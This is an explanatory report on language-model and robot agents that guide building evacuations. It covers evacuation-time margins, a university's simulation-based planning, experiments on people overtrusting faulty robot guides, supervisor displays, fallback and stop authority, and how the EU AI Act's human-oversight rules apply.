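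The 60 seconds are the margin of safety, so they aren't free time either. *Required Safe Egress Time* (Averill, Reneke and Peacock, 2008) recommends using distributions instead of single figures for evacuation times, and collecting the data from real emergencies rather than fire drills. Suppose 240 seconds is only the average, and the required time is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 25 seconds. The chance that the visitors need more than 300 seconds is then about 0.8%. A 20-second delay raises it to about 5%, and a 40-second delay to 21%.

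So the best arrangement in the table that uses an agent is still much worse than following a clear exit sign. Using an agent makes sense only when the marked exit is blocked or the agent's check replaces a longer search. On-the-spot approval should be limited to those cases too. If five groups ask one supervisor for approval at the same time and each request takes her 20 seconds, the last group waits 100 seconds, which is more than the margin.

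The calculation is also a strong reason to prepare the map in advance. Wardens can walk through the building with the agent's map, correct the room names and mark the refuges an engineer has chosen. During an alarm, the agent then has to check only what may have changed, such as smoke in the corridor or a locked door. Fixed cameras and door sensors could supply some of those checks without sending a robot. Somebody would have to update the map after every renovation.

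### A year of planning at a university

A university's emergency preparedness team has used language-model agents for planning. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes 16 months of work with five of the team's members. The final simulation covered the university's graduation ceremony, with about 13,000 agents in a model of the real stadium. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 decided what each simulated person would do and say, and a conventional program moved them around.

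The team rejected the first version, in which 100 simulated students spread misinformation online after a lockdown announcement. They thought the problem was important but couldn't compare the simulated messages with real ones, partly because some important communication may happen in private channels. The graduation ceremony was a better subject because it happens every year and anyone can watch the crowd leave.

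The team then found mistakes that the researchers had missed. Every simulated student walked at the same speed, and a preparedness specialist asked about people with disabilities, who might need an exit with a ramp. The simulation included only students and coordinators, and another specialist pointed out that each graduate might bring at least two family members. At the real ceremony in May 2025, more than half of the attendees were family or friends, and the worst congestion formed near the family seating, where students went to find their relatives.

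An approver with 20 seconds would have had little chance of noticing that half the crowd was missing. But the team didn't catch the omission in time during planning either. They had already used recordings of the version without families to train coordinators for that ceremony. Watching the real crowd exposed the mistake most clearly, which is a good reason to compare any plan with a real event or drill before relying on it.

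Li and colleagues used the simulation, with families added, to compare several changes. In a severe-weather evacuation, opening an unused exit at the northwestern corner cut by 23.0% the time needed for 80% of the crowd to leave. Moving the coordinators made little difference. The new exit also helped in a bomb threat, unless the threat was near it.

The team adopted two other proposals. One was to train coordinators to guide distant groups as well as nearby ones when a threat is localised, and the other was to set different procedures for different emergencies. The new exit went to a formal feasibility review.

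The 23.0% figure leaves out the last 20% of the crowd, about 2,600 people, who may include many of those who need the most help. The researchers also revised the simulation after watching the 2025 ceremony, then compared it with that same ceremony. The match gave them some confidence, but predicting the next year's crowd would be a harder test. They did not observe a real emergency or test whether the changes made anyone safer.

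It is also unclear how much the language model contributed to the finding about the exit. The exit helped because it was close to a major congestion area, and a conventional crowd simulation might have found that too. Li and colleagues leave that comparison to future work. The language model simulation was more clearly useful in the discussions, where the team noticed omissions, such as the missing families, and mentioned things that hadn't come up in the interviews.

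### Do people follow a faulty guide?

An agent that directs people directly needs them to follow good advice and reject bad advice. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) tested whether people reject bad advice. Each participant first watched a robot perform a guidance task without an emergency. The researchers then set off a fire alarm, filled the area with artificial smoke and let the participant choose whether to follow the robot.

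All 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it guide badly a few minutes earlier. The sample is small, but the result is hard to attribute to chance. Based on those 13, the true rate at which people follow a robot that has just performed badly is at least 79%, with one-sided 95% confidence.

The laboratory setting may explain part of the result. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans* reports several possible reasons the researchers considered. Participants may have known they weren't in danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought that following it was part of the experiment. They were also university students, who may trust technology more than other people do. Most of these reasons would make people more likely to follow the robot in an experiment than in a real fire.

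In further tests, people decided not to follow the robot only when it made an error during the emergency itself. Even then, some still went where it directed them, in some cases towards a dark room blocked by furniture. This suggests that telling visitors about an agent's past mistakes would protect them less than showing them that its current advice conflicts with what they can see.

People can also trust a guide too little. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, 2023) reports that in earlier simulation experiments, people often followed the crowd despite the robot's suggestions. This is compatible with the 2016 finding, because those participants had no crowd to follow. A lone visitor might follow a faulty robot into a dead end, while a crowd might ignore a robot that is right. If so, the first few people to move matter a great deal, because others may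 copy them whether the robot's advice was good or bad.

Whether people follow a robot and how closely they follow it are separate questions. In *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) filmed 14 people as a robot guided them through physical evacuations. They used the videos to build models that predict where a person will be next, then tested the models on data they had held back. Such models could make simulated evacuees more realistic, but 14 people are too few to show how often the public would follow a robot.

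Nayyar lists basic questions that designers still have to answer, such as whether people will follow a robot through a closed door, or follow it when it signals a change of direction. The second question matters for any agent that corrects itself. If the agent finds the back stairs locked, its new advice helps only if people are willing to turn round.

*Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) notes that the earlier experiments also had not established the effect of people's attitudes to automation, the cause of the emergency, or how human the robot looks. It proposes using virtual reality to study these factors because a realistic emergency is difficult to stage in person. Alan Wagner, one of the 2016 researchers, also worked on later studies in this group, so the evidence comes largely from one line of research rather than independent replications.

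These experiments concern robots that guide people. A language model can also give reasons, which might make people more willing to follow it whether it is right or wrong. To measure this, researchers could give some participants correct advice and others incorrect advice, with or without an explanation. If explanations raised compliance with correct advice from 80% to 95%, but with incorrect advice from 50% to 90%, they would have made people worse at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

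*Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) instead favours robots that keep out of evacuees' way over robots that guide them, citing the risk of overtrust, legal liability and ethical concerns. That is a sensible default for a robot that hasn't been shown to do better than an exit sign. But a robot that only keeps out of the way offers no guidance when the marked exit is blocked, which is when a good guide would be most useful.

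### What the supervisor should see

A human supervisor doesn't help much if she is as likely as the visitors to follow the agent. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, quotes a warning that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea. The supervisor needs information that could show her the agent's advice is wrong.

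Suppose the agent in the office advises, "Take the back stairs, because they are clear and away from the smoke." That sounds convincing. A display of the observations behind the same advice might look like this:

| Place | Entered | Last seen | What the camera showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor to the back stairs | yes | 12 seconds ago | Clear, lights on |
| Back stairs | no | never | Nothing |
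| Kitchenette | yes | 95 seconds ago | Smoke near the ceiling |
| Meeting room | no | never | Sign on the door only |

The supervisor now knows that the agent's recommendation is a guess, because the agent has never seen inside the staircase. She could not have known this from the recommendation alone. She can radio a warden near the stairs, check a camera or send the visitors the other way.

A wall will probably still be there next year, but a corridor that was clear 95 seconds ago may now be full of smoke. The display should therefore mark observations of smoke, doors and crowds as old after a time that depends on how quickly each can change. This matters especially for models that keep an old layout in memory after seeing a new one, as some did in *Theory of Space*.

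Each reason the agent gives should link to its evidence. If the agent claims that a room has no hazards, the supervisor should be able to open the picture that supports the claim. A program can label any claim without a picture as unsupported, but it can't guarantee that the model interpreted the picture correctly. The entries for rooms and times should come from the robot's log. If the language model filled them in, the supervisor would only be checking the model's claims against more of the model's output.

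The display should also state what would change the advice, for example, "If the door to the back stairs is locked, use the main stairs." A route-planning program can find the alternative by marking the door as locked on its map and searching again. The supervisor then knows which fact to check first and has another route ready if the door is locked.

A fluent explanation can't replace this information, since 23% to 40% of the checkable claims in EMRD's explanations were false. A message that five agents agree can't replace it either, because the agents may share the same mistaken assumption. If the display shows several agents, it should show which of them have looked at the place in question.

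A supervisor has only a few seconds to check a recommendation. Trainers could test whether that is enough time by planting errors in a drill. They would mix sound recommendations with ones that include rooms the agent hasn't seen, rely on old observations or give false reasons. They would count how many bad recommendations the supervisors approved and how many good ones they rejected. They would also time each decision, because a supervisor who takes 20 seconds to approve every recommendation delays people without making them safer.

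### Fallback and authority

When the agent fails, people need a fallback that doesn't depend on it. In a fire, they should use the marked exits first. If those are blocked, they should turn to the wardens, and to the fire service when it arrives or can be reached by phone. In a tornado or chemical release, they should follow the building's plan for that hazard.

The switch should happen automatically if the agent loses its connection, relies on observations that are too old, reports that it has no answer, or takes too long. An organisation can use the timeline to set the time limit. With a margin of 60 seconds, it might give the agent 20 seconds and then show a prewritten message such as "Follow the exit signs." The device should store this message so that it appears even when the model or the network is down.

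The plan should also name the people who can overrule the agent, including whoever decides on evacuation under OSHA's guidance. The team noted that authority at the university passes to the local police in a bomb threat or shooting, which limited some of the changes the team could make. An agent that kept giving the university's instructions after the police took over could send people the wrong way, so it also has to be told about the handover.

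Any warden or firefighter should be able to stop the agent at once without giving a reason, but only a named person should be able to restart it. Visitors should know that they can ignore its advice if they see smoke or a locked door. Only a trained person should decide to send people away from a usable marked exit. At night, when no trained person is available, the agent should offer only routes and refuges that people have approved in advance.

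### Would the EU treat it as high-risk?

The EU AI Act requires human oversight for the systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU product laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party assessment. A system is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act.

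An adviser for visitors in an ordinary office doesn't clearly fit either route. The nearest uses in Annex III are emergency dispatch and critical infrastructure.

The dispatch category covers systems that classify emergency calls or decide where to send firefighters, police and medical help. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples that are close to three of the four jobs:

- A platform that trains first responders in simulated emergencies is outside the category.
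- A tool that shows a commander on site where the casualties are is in the category but exempt, because it only organises facts.
- A tool that tells a call-taker which waiting calls are life-threatening is high-risk, although the call-taker decides what to do.

The last example shows that a system can still be classed as high-risk even if a human approves its decisions. But directing visitors to a staircase is different from dispatching firefighters, and the Commission gives no example of an agent that directs visitors.

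The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* lists an AI system that controls a cloud computing centre's fire alarms as high-risk. It doesn't mention fire alarms or evacuation advice in ordinary buildings.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act's definition of a safety component. The term now covers components intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, and components whose failure would endanger them. An evacuation adviser would easily fit that definition, but it would be high-risk only if it were also part of a relevant product or of critical infrastructure.

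Under the most likely reading of the amended Act, an agent used to protect people in a data centre could be high-risk, while the same agent on a visitor's phone in an ordinary office is not. A robot might also count as high-risk, depending on which product law covers it. For products under some of those laws, only a few of the Act's articles apply directly, and the article on human oversight is not one of them.

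This reading could change. The Commission published its guidelines as a draft on 19 May 2026 and says the examples are not exhaustive. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A company planning to sell such an agent would need advice on its exact product and use.

### What human oversight means in the Act

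If the agent is high-risk, its maker has to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes the 2026 amendments, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
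- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a person to approve every piece of advice. Its rule that two people must confirm a result applies to certain biometric identification systems. The article doesn't set a review time for supervisors, but oversight measures must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. An approval screen that nobody has time to read would be hard to defend as effective oversight.

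An agent that stops after sending people halfway down a corridor leaves them without directions. Its "safe state" would therefore have to include the fallback message and a warning to the wardens, whereas a factory machine may be safe once it stops moving.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amendment, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*) and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products. The European Commission adds that the Act doesn't automatically apply to every system on the market before the relevant date, and that significant modifications can affect whether it does.

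The owner of an ordinary office has good reason to follow Article 14 even if the law never requires it, because bad advice is as dangerous there as in a data centre.

### What the building still needs

Fire and building codes apply whatever software a building's owner installs. An agent that can describe the way out in the dark, for example, doesn't remove the need for the 1 lux of emergency lighting that codes require on escape routes. The rules vary by country and type of building, so the owner has to ask the local authority which ones apply.

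CFPA-E defines an escape route as part of the way from any point people can occupy to a final exit. If a locked door blocks that route, an agent can help the people inside by finding a detour, but the owner still has to unlock the door. The marked, lit and unobstructed routes that OSHA describes also have to work for people who have no phone, don't trust the agent or never hear its advice.

The owner also should not use the agent to justify a smaller margin of safety. An engineer could calculate that a smaller margin is enough by assuming that people with an AI guide will start moving sooner or choose shorter routes. None of the experiments above shows that they do, and the margin would still have to be large enough if the agent failed.
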